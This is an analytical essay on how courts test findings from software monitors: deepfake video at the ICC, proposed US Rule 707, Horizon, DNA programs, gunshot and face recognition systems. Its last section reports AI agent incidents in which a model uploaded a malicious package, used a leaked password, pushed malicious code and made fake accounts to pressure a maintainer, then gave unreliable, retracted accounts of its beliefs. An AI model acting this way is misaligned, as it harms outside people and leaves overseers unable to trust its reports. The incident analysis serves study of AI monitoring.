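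The ruling is a helpful model of how a judge can authenticate an anonymous video through its surroundings. But it has no legal force, and Bellingcat was testing its own method. The organizers limited the time and the number of witnesses. The defence hardly challenged the chain of custody and didn't ask Twitter for its records, although the post was still online. One of the judge's reasons was that a few hours was too short to make a sophisticated forgery, but video generators now need only minutes. The pilot's admission that he had carried out an attack that day also made her task easier.

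No software had identified anything in the video. If a detector had supplied the key fact, the analyst would have needed to explain the detector's errors as well as draw on his experience.

### What twelve ICC judges told researchers

Between October 2022 and March 2025, McDermott and colleagues interviewed 11 sitting ICC judges and one who had recently retired about "user-generated evidence", meaning recordings that people make on their own devices. The court normally has 18 judges. The team recruited the judges by email, promised them anonymity, and held eight interviews in person and four by video call. Two researchers coded the transcripts separately and then compared the themes.

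Only one of the 12 wanted new rules of admissibility. Five valued such recordings as a visual account of events in real time, and four said that they could reduce the need for witnesses. Four worried about the volume of material. Almost all said it was important to know the source. One asked how a judge could know that an authentic recording showed a genuine event rather than a staged one.

Nine judges had heard of deepfakes before the study. The group did not think AI would make it much easier for lawyers to get genuine evidence thrown out, since an objection would need a reasonable basis. They disagreed somewhat about who must prove authenticity. One said the party relying on a recording must prove it is real. Another thought it inefficient to demand technical proof for every item, particularly when the other side hasn't contested it. Several expected lawyers to check their own evidence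 and challenge their opponents'.

The study interviewed two-thirds of the small court's judges, but judges who agree to discuss digital evidence may be more interested in it than those who decline. It recorded what judges said they would do but didn't give them real and fake videos to assess, so their confidence is not evidence that they could tell the two apart. The interviews may also have influenced some answers. Two of the three judges who had not known about deepfakes learned of them from the study's documents, and the interviewers reassured one of these judges that a very convincing fake of a war crime would be rather difficult to make, a claim that was more plausible then than it is now.

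The main gap for AI monitors is that nobody asked the judges about findings produced by software. The judges rely on the parties to expose bad evidence, which may work for a video both sides can watch but is much less safe for a classifier only one side can run.

### What the defence needs

A fair trial requires equality of arms, meaning that neither side should have to present its case at a substantial disadvantage. De Arcos Tejerizo argues in *Digital evidence and fair trial rights at the International Criminal Court* (2023) that digital evidence may widen the gap between prosecution and defence because obtaining, analyzing and assessing it takes so much expertise. The groups that collect recordings of atrocities also tend to look for evidence of guilt. Hamilton therefore treats fair trial rights as one of three main concerns about such material in *User-Generated Evidence*.

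One of the interviewed judges imagined an organization that receives 15,000 videos and passes 1,000 to the prosecutor. The defence would want to see the rest, but the prosecutor wouldn't have them. If the other 14,000 videos averaged two minutes, watching them once would take about 467 hours, or nearly 12 weeks of full-time work for one person. The selection matters even if every selected video is genuine. A munition detector isn't designed to flag a clip of an artillery position next to a school, although that clip might be the defence's best evidence.

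To test a finding, the defence needs access to the unselected material and a practical way to search it. It could use the same software with different search terms, or train a detector for military vehicles. It also needs the footage around any flagged frame. The Leiden Guidelines on videos advise a party that offers excerpts to state whether the full footage was available and who made the cuts, and note that the other side may offer further excerpts for context. In the ICC trial of the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda, the judges let the prosecution extend clips the defence had chosen, to show why community leaders were at an event.

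To test the software, a defence expert would need the model file, the settings, the test results and permission to run the model on new examples. Suppose the developer reports a false positive rate of 1 percent on ordinary street scenes. The expert might run the model on 200 pictures of broken pipes and car parts from the shelled town and get 24 flags, a false positive rate of 12 percent that cross-examination would not have revealed.

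ICC rules let the defence inspect relevant material that the prosecutor holds or controls, which may not include a private company's model or an archive's logs. A prosecutor who plans to rely on a finding should therefore obtain the model or logs with it. If the supplier refuses to let the defence examine them, judges have a good reason to exclude the finding or use it only as a lead, because Article 69(4) lets them consider prejudice to a fair trial.

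Someone also has to explain the finding in court. Gillett and Fan point out that open-source investigators have no general accreditation system and often work in groups, while courts are used to questioning a single expert. They propose a six-factor test for recognizing such experts and call for methods that others can repeat. With an AI monitor, one person may have labelled the training images, another set the flagging threshold, and a third reviewed the flag. The defence may need to question all three, because the reviewer probably can't explain why the network often confuses pipes with munitions.

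Defence teams seldom have the money for this kind of testing. The ICC's regulations let judges appoint an expert or have the parties instruct one jointly, which would spread the cost and give both sides the same test results. But a joint expert can't replace the defence's own adviser, who can suggest which mistakes to look for and keep unhelpful results confidential. The same access could also help clear a defendant. A satellite finding that a village was already in ruins a month before a commander arrived would be strong evidence in his favour, if his lawyers could find it and show that the monitor had read the images correctly.

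## How courts test conclusions reached by software

Common-law courts test a witness mainly by cross-examination. A lawyer can ask how well the witness could see and whether he has a reason to lie. The lawyer can't cross-examine a program that identifies a destroyed building, and the person who presents its output may know nothing about how it works.

In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man charged with illegally re-entering the United States said he had still been in Mexico when border agents arrested him. Prosecutors offered a Google Earth image with a digital tack marking the coordinates of the arrest, north of the border. If a person had placed the tack by hand, it would have been hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its content is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement. But Google's program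 had placed the tack automatically, and the appeals court held that a statement generated by a program isn't hearsay. It said concerns about malfunctions should be addressed under the rules on authentication.

This is sensible for a tack, whose position anyone can check on another map. But it also removes the main safeguard for software that draws harder conclusions, so something else has to replace it. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that courts should test a machine's credibility in other ways, such as examining its design and giving the other side access to it before trial.

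### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

American law already has a test for conclusions that jurors can't easily check themselves. From 1923 many courts asked only whether experts in the field generally accepted a method, under a decision called *Frye*. Some states still do. The Supreme Court replaced this test in federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a dispute over whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects. It told judges to consider, among other things:

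- whether anyone can test the method, and has tested it
- whether the method has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people use it
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now contains the resulting requirements. The party offering an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury or judge, is based on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment added the "more likely than not" standard to the rule because many judges had been leaving these questions to juries.

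*Daubert* sets no maximum error rate and doesn't specify which error rate a court needs, so a developer could truthfully offer a detector's recall when the dispute is about false alarms. The last requirement of Rule 702, that the method be reliably applied to the facts of the case, is more useful for monitors, because a method can be sound in general and still fail under the conditions of a particular case.

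### How output without an expert can avoid the test

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so if a remote-sensing specialist relies on a damage monitor to testify that a building collapsed, the judge must examine the monitor's reliability as part of the specialist's method. Jesse Furman is the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) explains that the rule doesn't clearly apply when a party offers the output without an expert. His example is facial recognition presented by someone who merely "pressed the button". Under Rule 902(13), a party can also submit some computer output with a written certificate instead of a live witness.

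The output still needs authentication. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate it by describing the process that produced it and showing that the process gives "an accurate result". The party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. This is a weaker test of reliability than Rule 702, under which the judge personally has to find reliability more likely than not.

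Critics say that Rule 901(b)(9) confuses authenticity with reliability. Hashes and logs can show that a printout came from a particular detector, but not how likely the detector was to be right. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, studies federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 to find out what abolishing the rule would change. According to the essay, the committee's reporter warned in October 2025 that abolition could make simple machine output harder to authenticate.

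The vocabulary adds to the confusion. EDRM's *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence* quotes a complaint that one rule uses "accurate" and another "reliable", although scientists call a method "reliable" if it gives consistent results and "valid" if it gives correct ones. A detector that makes the same mistake every time is reliable only in the scientists' sense.

### Proposed Rule 707

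The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a law firm's summary, reports that the committee voted 8 to 1 on 2 May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. On 7 May 2026 it decided not to advance the rule but had a revised version to study further.

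| | Published in August 2025 | Revised draft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" output that would be expert testimony if a person gave it | The same, but only if it is a product of artificial intelligence |
| Test | The four requirements of Rule 702 | The same four requirements |
| Expert needed to admit it | Not specified | Ordinarily yes, with exceptions |
| Notice to the other side | Not specified | Required |
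| Exempt | Simple scientific instruments | Facts a court may accept without proof |

The committee note that accompanies the revised draft is the closest thing American courts have to a checklist for AI monitors. Under the note, judges should consider whether the training data represents the population in the case and whether anyone has validated the process in sufficiently similar circumstances. They should also consider what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit its output. Other factors are whether bodies independent of the developer have evaluated the system and can get access to it, and whether the opposing party has received about as much information as a human expert would have to disclose.

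VFRAME's submunition detector would do well on some of these points, since its developers published how they built it and what threshold they used. But very little of its test set came from social media, so a prosecutor using it on a social media video would need it tested on that kind of footage. The radar maps of damage in Ukraine would be harder to defend in a dispute about a single building.

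Often nobody can explain how a neural network reached a particular result. Under the draft note, a judge should in most such cases find that the party offering the result hasn't shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert explain how developers trained the system and by showing a low error rate, for instance through validation studies. Courts would admit results from most image-searching monitors only under this exception, so admission would depend on the quality of the validation.

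The note goes too far in treating output that passes Rule 702 or 707 as automatically satisfying Rule 901(b)(9) on the grounds that the reliability standard is higher. That reasoning works for the accuracy of the process, but a court would still need the processing records to link the output to that detector and to the video in the case.

### The arguments over the rule

Supporters of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 want to stop parties from avoiding the safeguards for expert testimony by presenting software output without an expert. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the published version for this reason, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*. Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association consider this already a problem, especially in criminal cases.

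Others doubt the gap is real. U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) includes testimony from a witness who searched the case law in January 2026 and found no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. That doesn't contradict the civil liberties groups, since facial recognition is not generative AI and many rulings on evidence never appear in published opinions. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. Existing rules let a careful judge exclude bad output, but they don't clearly require the judge to examine its reliability, and an overworked judge may not do so unless required.

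The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, praised the aims of Rule 707, which is meant to keep out weak AI evidence, but predicted that its wording would encourage unreliable evidence, according to *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026). The worry is reasonable, because setting conditions for admitting AI output without an expert confirms that courts can admit it. In response, the revised draft normally requires an expert, though this makes AI evidence more expensive for poor defendants as well as for companies.

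Even so, the expert might testify only at the admissibility hearing, not before the jury. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), which represents corporations and defense lawyers, asks in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether anyone can then test the evidence properly at trial. The draft note acknowledges the problem and suggests letting the opponent present contrary data or inconsistent earlier outputs, and having the judge warn jurors not to assume that output is reliable just because a machine produced it.

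Most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Roth proposed the narrower "computer-generated conclusions", which would exclude photographs and call logs but include a program's output that two faces match. The committee instead switched to "artificial intelligence" and used the definition in a 2020 statute, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Roth's wording seems better for monitors, because lawyers could dispute whether NORSAR's formula for locating explosions counts as AI, and the answer doesn't affect whether its locations are right.

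Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt would avoid a new reliability rule by treating AI statements as hearsay. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) carries the abstract of his article. Under his proposal, a police officer couldn't simply testify that ChatGPT had identified the culprit, just as he generally can't repeat what a bystander told him. The committee thinks hearsay law fits badly because its remedy is cross-examination. Bellin replies that the existing framework is well suited to sorting acceptable AI evidence from the rest. One of hearsay law's many exceptions, however, covers records that organizations make routinely. A log of every flag a monitor raises might qualify unless the opponent showed that the log was untrustworthy, which would bring the dispute back to error rates.

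### The October conference

The committee planned to hear from technology experts and lawyers at its next meeting, which PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) announced for 15 October 2026 in Boston. The conference did not produce a rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project amid disputes over burdens on lawyers and how to define AI. Even if the committee revives Rule 707, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that it was more than three years from taking effect.

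The conference also discussed deepfakes. The committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) to address them and is keeping it in reserve. Under the draft, someone who claims that an item is AI-generated must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is. The party offering the item must then show that it is more likely than not authentic. A witness who recognizes a voice would ordinarily not be enough for this second step, because a good clone would fool the witness too. The first step requires more than the specific reasons for doubt in Dashti's proposal for the ICC, so it would be even harder to meet for someone who knows a recording is false but can't find the flaw.

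The committee has held back partly because few judges report such disputes. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, only 15 of 931 judges had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). The survey counts objections by lawyers, so it would miss any fake that nobody noticed.

### England's presumption and the Post Office

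Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that a computer was working properly before a criminal court in England and Wales could consider its records. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought the requirement burdensome and believed that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by wrong data entry. Parliament repealed the section in 1999. Courts then applied an old common-law presumption that machines work properly unless there is evidence that they don't.

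In the same year, the Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster who ran the branch, and often prosecuted them. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned most of the rest by statute in 2024.

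The Post Office's conduct was also a cause. The Court of Appeal strongly criticized it for failing to investigate problems and to disclose what it knew. The presumption made those failures more damaging, because defendants had to produce evidence of a fault, and that evidence was in the Post Office's and Fujitsu's files. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, had an expert witness and repeatedly asked for more Horizon data. A jury convicted her in 2010 of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant.

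Horizon also shows why "it nearly always works" is a poor argument in a criminal case. Suppose that 12,000 branches each produce accounts once a month, and the software is 99.99 percent accurate, wrongly reporting a serious shortfall in only one set of accounts in 10,000. That would still create about 14 false shortfalls a year. Prosecutors see only the accounts that show a shortfall, so if 14 sub-postmasters a year steal enough to produce a similar one, about half of the shortfalls that reach a prosecutor are false.

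The revised Rule 707 would probably not have helped Misra, since Horizon recorded and added up transactions and made no predictions. Restoring section 69 might not have helped much either, because Horizon worked most of the time and a Fujitsu engineer could have certified in good faith that it was working. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (Marshall et al., 2021), written by a group of lawyers and computer scientists, proposes a better approach, in which the party relying on a system first discloses its known errors, change records and audits, then discloses more if these raise doubts. Developers of serious software keep these records anyway, and a defendant who receives them doesn't have to guess what might have gone wrong.

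The presumption was still the law in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing it, which ran until April. One of its main questions was how to distinguish complex systems from routine digital material such as text messages and photographs. Much the same problem of definition has delayed the Americans.

### AI-enhanced video in Washington state

*Washington v. Puloka* (2024) is an early ruling on AI-enhanced video. Joshua Puloka claimed self-defense against murder charges over a 2021 shooting that killed three people outside a bar near Seattle. His lawyers wanted to show the jury a bystander's phone video that an editor had sharpened with Topaz Labs software. Washington applies the older *Frye* test, so the judge asked whether forensic video analysts generally accepted the method.

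The judge found that they did not and excluded the enhanced version, though both sides could still use the original video. The defense's expert didn't know what videos the developers had trained the software on. The prosecution's expert testified that the software had added and changed detail. The enhanced images had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, so the software must have generated roughly 94 percent of them. The judge objected that the software's "opaque methods" showed what the model "thinks" should be there, and that the jury would face a trial within a trial about the process.

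This was the right result on the evidence he had, though general acceptance was a somewhat indirect way to reach it. The software could be tested directly by filming people holding guns, phones and nothing, degrading the footage to the quality of the bystander's video, enhancing it, and counting how often the software adds or removes an object. If it turned one empty hand in 500 into a hand with a gun, a court could weigh that error rate. Without such a test, nobody could say how much of the enhanced picture was accurate.

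The case also shows that strict rules don't always protect defendants, since the accused offered the AI output and the prosecution had it excluded. An accused person who can't afford a validation study will have more evidence of this kind excluded than a police laboratory will.

### DNA mixtures and secret source code

Courts have much more experience with software that interprets mixed DNA. A swab from a gun may carry DNA from four people, some of them represented by only a few cells, and analysts often can't separate the profiles by eye. Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix simulate many possible combinations of contributors and calculate a likelihood ratio:

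LR = Pr(DNA data | the suspect contributed) / Pr(DNA data | an unknown person contributed instead)

DNA software makes the decisive inference, so it matters as much as the software behind a radar map of damage. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024) gave DNA software as an example of what the planned federal rule would cover.

American courts have disagreed about whether the defense may read a program's source code. In *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), a Pennsylvania appeals court accepted TrueAllele without disclosure of its code, reasoning that scientists can validate a program even when its code is secret. A California appeals court blocked disclosure in the Chubbs case in 2015, partly to protect trade secrets. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld a conviction based on TrueAllele. The court rejected the argument that the code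 was an accuser whom the defendant had a right to confront, and noted that TrueAllele's creator had testified.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), by contrast, a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to TrueAllele's code under a protective order so that the defense could challenge the program's reliability before trial. In a federal case in New York in 2016, Judge Valerie Caproni, who later served on the evidence committee that drafted Rule 707, ordered the city's laboratory to release the code of its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. A defense expert who read the code found an undocumented function that discarded some of the DNA data in certain circumstances without notifying the user. The laboratory maintained that the results were sound, but the program did not work exactly as its published description said.

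*United States v. Gissantaner* (2021) concerned whether STRmix, a DNA-analysis program, had been validated for the kind of sample in the case. The program had produced a ratio of 49 million to 1 linking the defendant to a gun, although his supposed share of the DNA was only about 7 percent. In 2016, a council of presidential science advisers had found enough evidence for using such programs on three-person mixtures only where the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the DNA. The trial judge excluded the result, but a federal appeals court reversed, relying on the *Daubert* factors and later research. The reversal is defensible only if that research covered mixtures as lopsided as the one on the gun. Similarly, a court assessing a mine detector used in tall grass would need to know whether its tests included tall grass.

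### Can independent testing replace the code?

Testing has a large advantage over reading source code because it measures errors. Someone who reads every line of TrueAllele still won't know how often it links innocent people to a crime. Reading the code would also be slow. TrueAllele's maker told the New Jersey court that the program had about 170,000 lines, which would take eight and a half years of full-time work to read at ten lines an hour.

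An outsider can check likelihood ratios without seeing any code. If a program's ratios are correct, the share of non-contributors who receive a ratio of x or more can't exceed 1/x:

Pr(LR ≥ x | the person did not contribute) ≤ 1/x

Testers can check a program that analyzes DNA mixtures by having it compare mixtures of known origin with 100,000 people who did not contribute to them. At most about 100 of those people should get a likelihood ratio of 1,000 or higher. If 900 do, the program overstates its evidence. The same test would work for a munition detector whose developers reported its findings as likelihood ratios.

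Testing can miss rare faults. If a bug affects one case in 10,000, a thousand independent tests would miss it about 90 percent of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), and a thousand tests without an error show only that the error rate is probably below 0.3 percent. A programmer might spot the bug in an afternoon by noticing that the software mishandles an unusual input. Once the bug is found, a defendant can also check whether it affected his own case, which he can't learn from an average error rate. In 2015 authorities in Queensland confirmed that a coding error in STRmix had affected 60 criminal cases.

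Two programs can also both test well and still disagree about a particular sample. William Thompson's *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (2023) describes a federal case in which STRmix and TrueAllele analyzed the same evidence. Both results favored the explanation that the defendant had not contributed DNA, but STRmix's likelihood ratio was 24 and TrueAllele's was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million. If the same ratios had favored the prosecution, a jury might have acquitted on the first and convicted on the second. Someone has to examine the assumptions inside each program to find out why the results differed.

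A product has not been independently tested if its vendor publishes its own studies and refuses licenses to critics. Developers wrote or co-wrote much of the research on these DNA programs, and in a 2021 draft review, the US standards agency NIST found too little public data for outsiders to assess how reliable DNA mixture interpretation is. The committee's draft note for Rule 707 includes access for outside researchers among its points, and courts could adopt that point without waiting for the rule.

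Source code is less useful to the defense when the software is a neural network. A munition detector's source code may be a few hundred ordinary lines that load a model and draw boxes. Its behavior comes from millions of learned numbers in the model file, and an expert can learn very little by reading them. The defense gains far more from running the exact model on pictures it chooses. The code that prepares the video for the model still matters and is usually short enough to read.

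Independent testing can replace routine disclosure of the code only when the tests resemble the case, outsiders can run the exact version used, and the party relying on the software discloses its known errors. When a result decides a criminal case and nobody can check it by eye, the defense should also get the code under a protective order. Trade secrets are a weak reason to refuse, since courts regularly protect them in commercial disputes by limiting who may read them. A company that won't accept those terms may withhold the code, but the prosecution should then have to prove its case without the program.

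## Standards for automated monitors outside armed conflict

Scientists can test DNA software on mixtures they made themselves. Police departments and AI companies could test many of their monitors almost as thoroughly, because they or their suppliers own the equipment and keep the records, and someone can usually go and check a finding. Most of these advantages are missing in war. Comparing the two settings helps separate the standards any finding should meet from allowances that make sense only for evidence from a war zone.

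### From a loud noise to a police alert

ShotSpotter, the best-known gunshot detector in American cities, uses microphones on roofs and lampposts. Like NORSAR's seismic system, it works from arrival times. If sensors 1 and 2 record a bang at times t₁ and t₂, its source x must satisfy

d(x, 1) − d(x, 2) = c × (t₁ − t₂)

where d is distance and c is the speed of sound, about 343 meters per second. Each pair of sensors narrows the source down to a curve, and the curves from three or more sensors cross near the right place. If an echo makes a bang seem to reach one sensor a tenth of a second late, the calculated difference in distance is wrong by 34 meters.

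SoundThinking sells a gunshot detection system whose software classifies a sound as gunfire or as something else, such as fireworks. A reviewer at the company listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police, usually within a minute. Officers then go and look, so the alert starts out as a lead.

SoundThinking has advertised an accuracy of 97 percent for ShotSpotter. An outside consultancy calculated this figure from errors that police customers had reported, so an alert counted as correct if officers found nothing but did not report an error. In *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology*, Chicago's Office of Inspector General (2021) instead counted the alerts after which officers had recorded evidence of a gun crime. It found 4,556 among the 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021, or 9.1 percent.

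New York's figures help explain the gap. A 2024 audit by the city's comptroller reported that police responded to 940 alerts in June 2023, of which they confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded, and could not settle the other 771. If all the unsettled alerts were false, precision was 13 percent. If all were real, it was 95 percent. Both extremes are unlikely, because a real shooting may leave no casings if the shooter picks them up or uses a revolver, and a firework may also leave no trace. The audits show that neither the company nor the police knew how many alerts were false, so they can't be used to conclude that nine in ten were.

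A city could narrow this range far more easily than a conflict monitor could. Police can measure recall by firing live rounds at known places. Testers did this in a 2006 study funded by the National Institute of Justice, and the system detected 99.6 percent of 234 shots. To measure precision, a city could pick a random sample of alerts, search those scenes thoroughly and check nearby cameras, instead of relying on what busy officers happened to find.

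The Chicago inspectors also found that some officers cited the general frequency of alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping people there. If most alerts are unconfirmed, frequent alerts may partly reflect frequent fireworks. Even an accurate total is very weak evidence about any one pedestrian.

### Reclassified sounds in court

American courts have been more willing to accept gunshot alerts as a reason to investigate than as proof. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld a traffic stop that followed an alert, but the court also relied on other facts, including emergency calls, and questioned whether a single alert would have been enough. Courts disagree about admitting evidence from gunshot detection systems at trial. Nebraska's Supreme Court approved expert testimony based on such a system in *State v. Hill* (2014), a murder case. In *People v.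 Hardy* (2021), a California appeals court ruled that the trial judge should have held a hearing on whether the method was scientifically accepted before admitting the evidence.

In two prosecutions, staff had changed an automated monitor's result. In one, police in Rochester, New York, shot Silvon Simmons in 2016 and accused him of firing at an officer. ShotSpotter's software had classified the sounds as a helicopter, but company staff changed this to gunfire. Police, who said they had fired four shots, asked an analyst to look for more, and the analyst found a fifth. A jury acquitted Simmons of attempted murder but convicted him of possessing a gun. The judge later threw out that conviction, finding the ShotSpotter evidence too unreliable to support it. In a civil suit, Simmons alleged that the company and the police had lost or destroyed the original audio.

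In Chicago, prosecutors charged Michael Williams with killing a passenger in his car in 2020. Motherboard reported in 2021 that ShotSpotter's software had labeled the sound a firework, that a reviewer had changed the label to gunfire, and that a later report gave a different location, closer to the prosecution's account. ShotSpotter denied altering evidence. Prosecutors withdrew the ShotSpotter evidence and then dropped the case, after Williams had spent almost a year in jail.

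Companies employ reviewers to correct the software, so a changed label isn't suspicious in itself. The court needs to know what the reviewer knew when changing it. A reviewer who relabels a sound within a minute has only the recording and perhaps the software's guess, but one who listens again months later may know how many shots the police need to account for. A trial court should therefore see every label with its time and author, and any request that prompted a change.

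The original audio is also essential, because outside experts cannot do a blind review without it. A company that operates the microphones and sells its reports to prosecutors can automatically copy each disputed recording, so a court has little reason to excuse a missing one.

### A face match is only a lead

Police face recognition software converts a face into a list of numbers, compares it with the faces in a database, such as one of driver's license photos, and ranks the most similar ones. If the software wrongly matches one innocent person in a million, a search of ten million photos will produce about ten innocent candidates. Many systems return a fixed number of candidates even when the culprit isn't in the database.

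Most American police policies treat a facial recognition match as a lead that does not justify an arrest. The report that Detroit police received about Robert Williams said this in bold capitals. Someone had stolen watches from a shop in October 2018, and a search in March 2019 matched a blurry security image to Williams's old license photo. Detectives put the photo in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the same security video but not the theft. She picked Williams. Police arrested him in front of his family in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

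The detectives had followed up the lead in a way that was unlikely to expose the error. The software had searched millions of faces for one that resembled the man in the video, so a person comparing the same faces was likely to make the same mistake. Suppose a witness would pick the real culprit 80 percent of the time and a random innocent person 5 percent of the time. The witness's pick would then multiply the odds of guilt by 16. If the innocent person is a lookalike whom the witness would pick 60 percent of the time, the pick multiplies the odds by only about 1.3.

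Evidence other than his face, such as phone records or the stolen watches, would have been better corroboration. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face match and a photo lineup. She was eight months pregnant, and officers could have checked before the arrest that the woman they were looking for was not visibly pregnant. Police can make such checks within a day, while an investigator of a shelled village may wait months for a witness.

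Officers can also hide that the evidence was only a lead. A Louisiana detective obtained a warrant for Randal Quran Reid, a Georgia man, by citing a "credible source" without mentioning that it was face recognition software. Reid spent six days in jail over thefts in a state he said he had never visited. A January 2025 *Washington Post* investigation found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a face recognition match, without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. It also found at least eight wrongful arrests.

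A warning printed on a report seems too weak, perhaps for the same reasons that radiologists defer to software. Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams turned the warning into a procedure. Police may not arrest someone based on a match alone, or on a match followed directly by a photo lineup. They need independent evidence before the lineup. This rule would suit conflict monitors too, because an analyst who looks at a building only after software has marked it as destroyed is in a similar position to the contractor.

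Defendants also need to know that a search took place. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to disclose information about a facial recognition search, including the software's error rates, any edits to the image and the other candidates from the search. A state center had found no match before New York police found a possible one, and a defendant who never learns of the first search can't ask why the results differed.

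### What a transcript proves about an AI agent

Some monitors watch other software, such as AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by sending commands to other programs and reading their replies. An agent's transcript records the commands, the replies, and often the model's chain of thought, which is the text it writes while working out what to do next. In 2026 investigators used such transcripts to reconstruct several attacks by agents on real computer systems.

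*An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, covers four incidents involving the company's Claude models. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data in a mock network. The instructions said there was no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration, there was. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used a password leaked from one of them to enter a company's database.

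The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a separate incident in July 2026. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 test runs.

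An intact transcript is strong evidence that a model sent a command and received a particular reply. It is weaker evidence of what happened in the outside world, since the reply could come from a simulation. Records held by someone else, such as the library's own upload log, can close that gap. UK AISI discovered its incident partly through such a source when, according to its *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems.

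A transcript also needs provenance. When an agent's record grows too long, software replaces the earlier part with a summary, and the model continues from that. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found that the summary in the AISI incident used words like "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems. Anyone given only the summary would read the model's mistake as a fact about the test. Operators should store the full original next to each summary.

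Searching transcripts raises the same questions about recall as searching a video archive. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents from a review of 141,006 runs. The search had missed a group of transcripts from runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and a Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million that a first filter had flagged. This scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. A search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴), so the result is reassuring but not conclusive. Monitoring can also have gaps in coverage, so the absence of a flag does not prove that nothing happened.

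### Why the agent's own account is weaker

In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real targets, apparently because it believed they were part of the simulation. Claude had repeatedly described the internet as simulated in its chain of thought. In September, Anthropic withdrew the explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements.

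The company had since tested those statements. It showed the replies from the PyPI incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 percent of them to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its chain of thought only about 1 percent of the time. The model could evidently recognize the evidence but did so far less often while pursuing the task.

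Mythos 5's answers also depended on how investigators asked. When they paused the transcript and asked whether its actions might do real harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13 percent of the time, but 27 percent of the time if they described the question as a private note. When it admitted a small chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it took the admission back in 56 percent of cases and said that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7 percent.

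People also give unreliable reasons for what they did, and courts still listen to them. But a language model's explanation is new text generated from the transcript, and nobody has shown that it reliably describes the process that produced the action. The chain of thought has the advantage of coming before the action, but it can still be incomplete, and Järviniemi and colleagues caution that they had no clear way to verify it. The models they tested reasoned about harm in only 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which they attacked.

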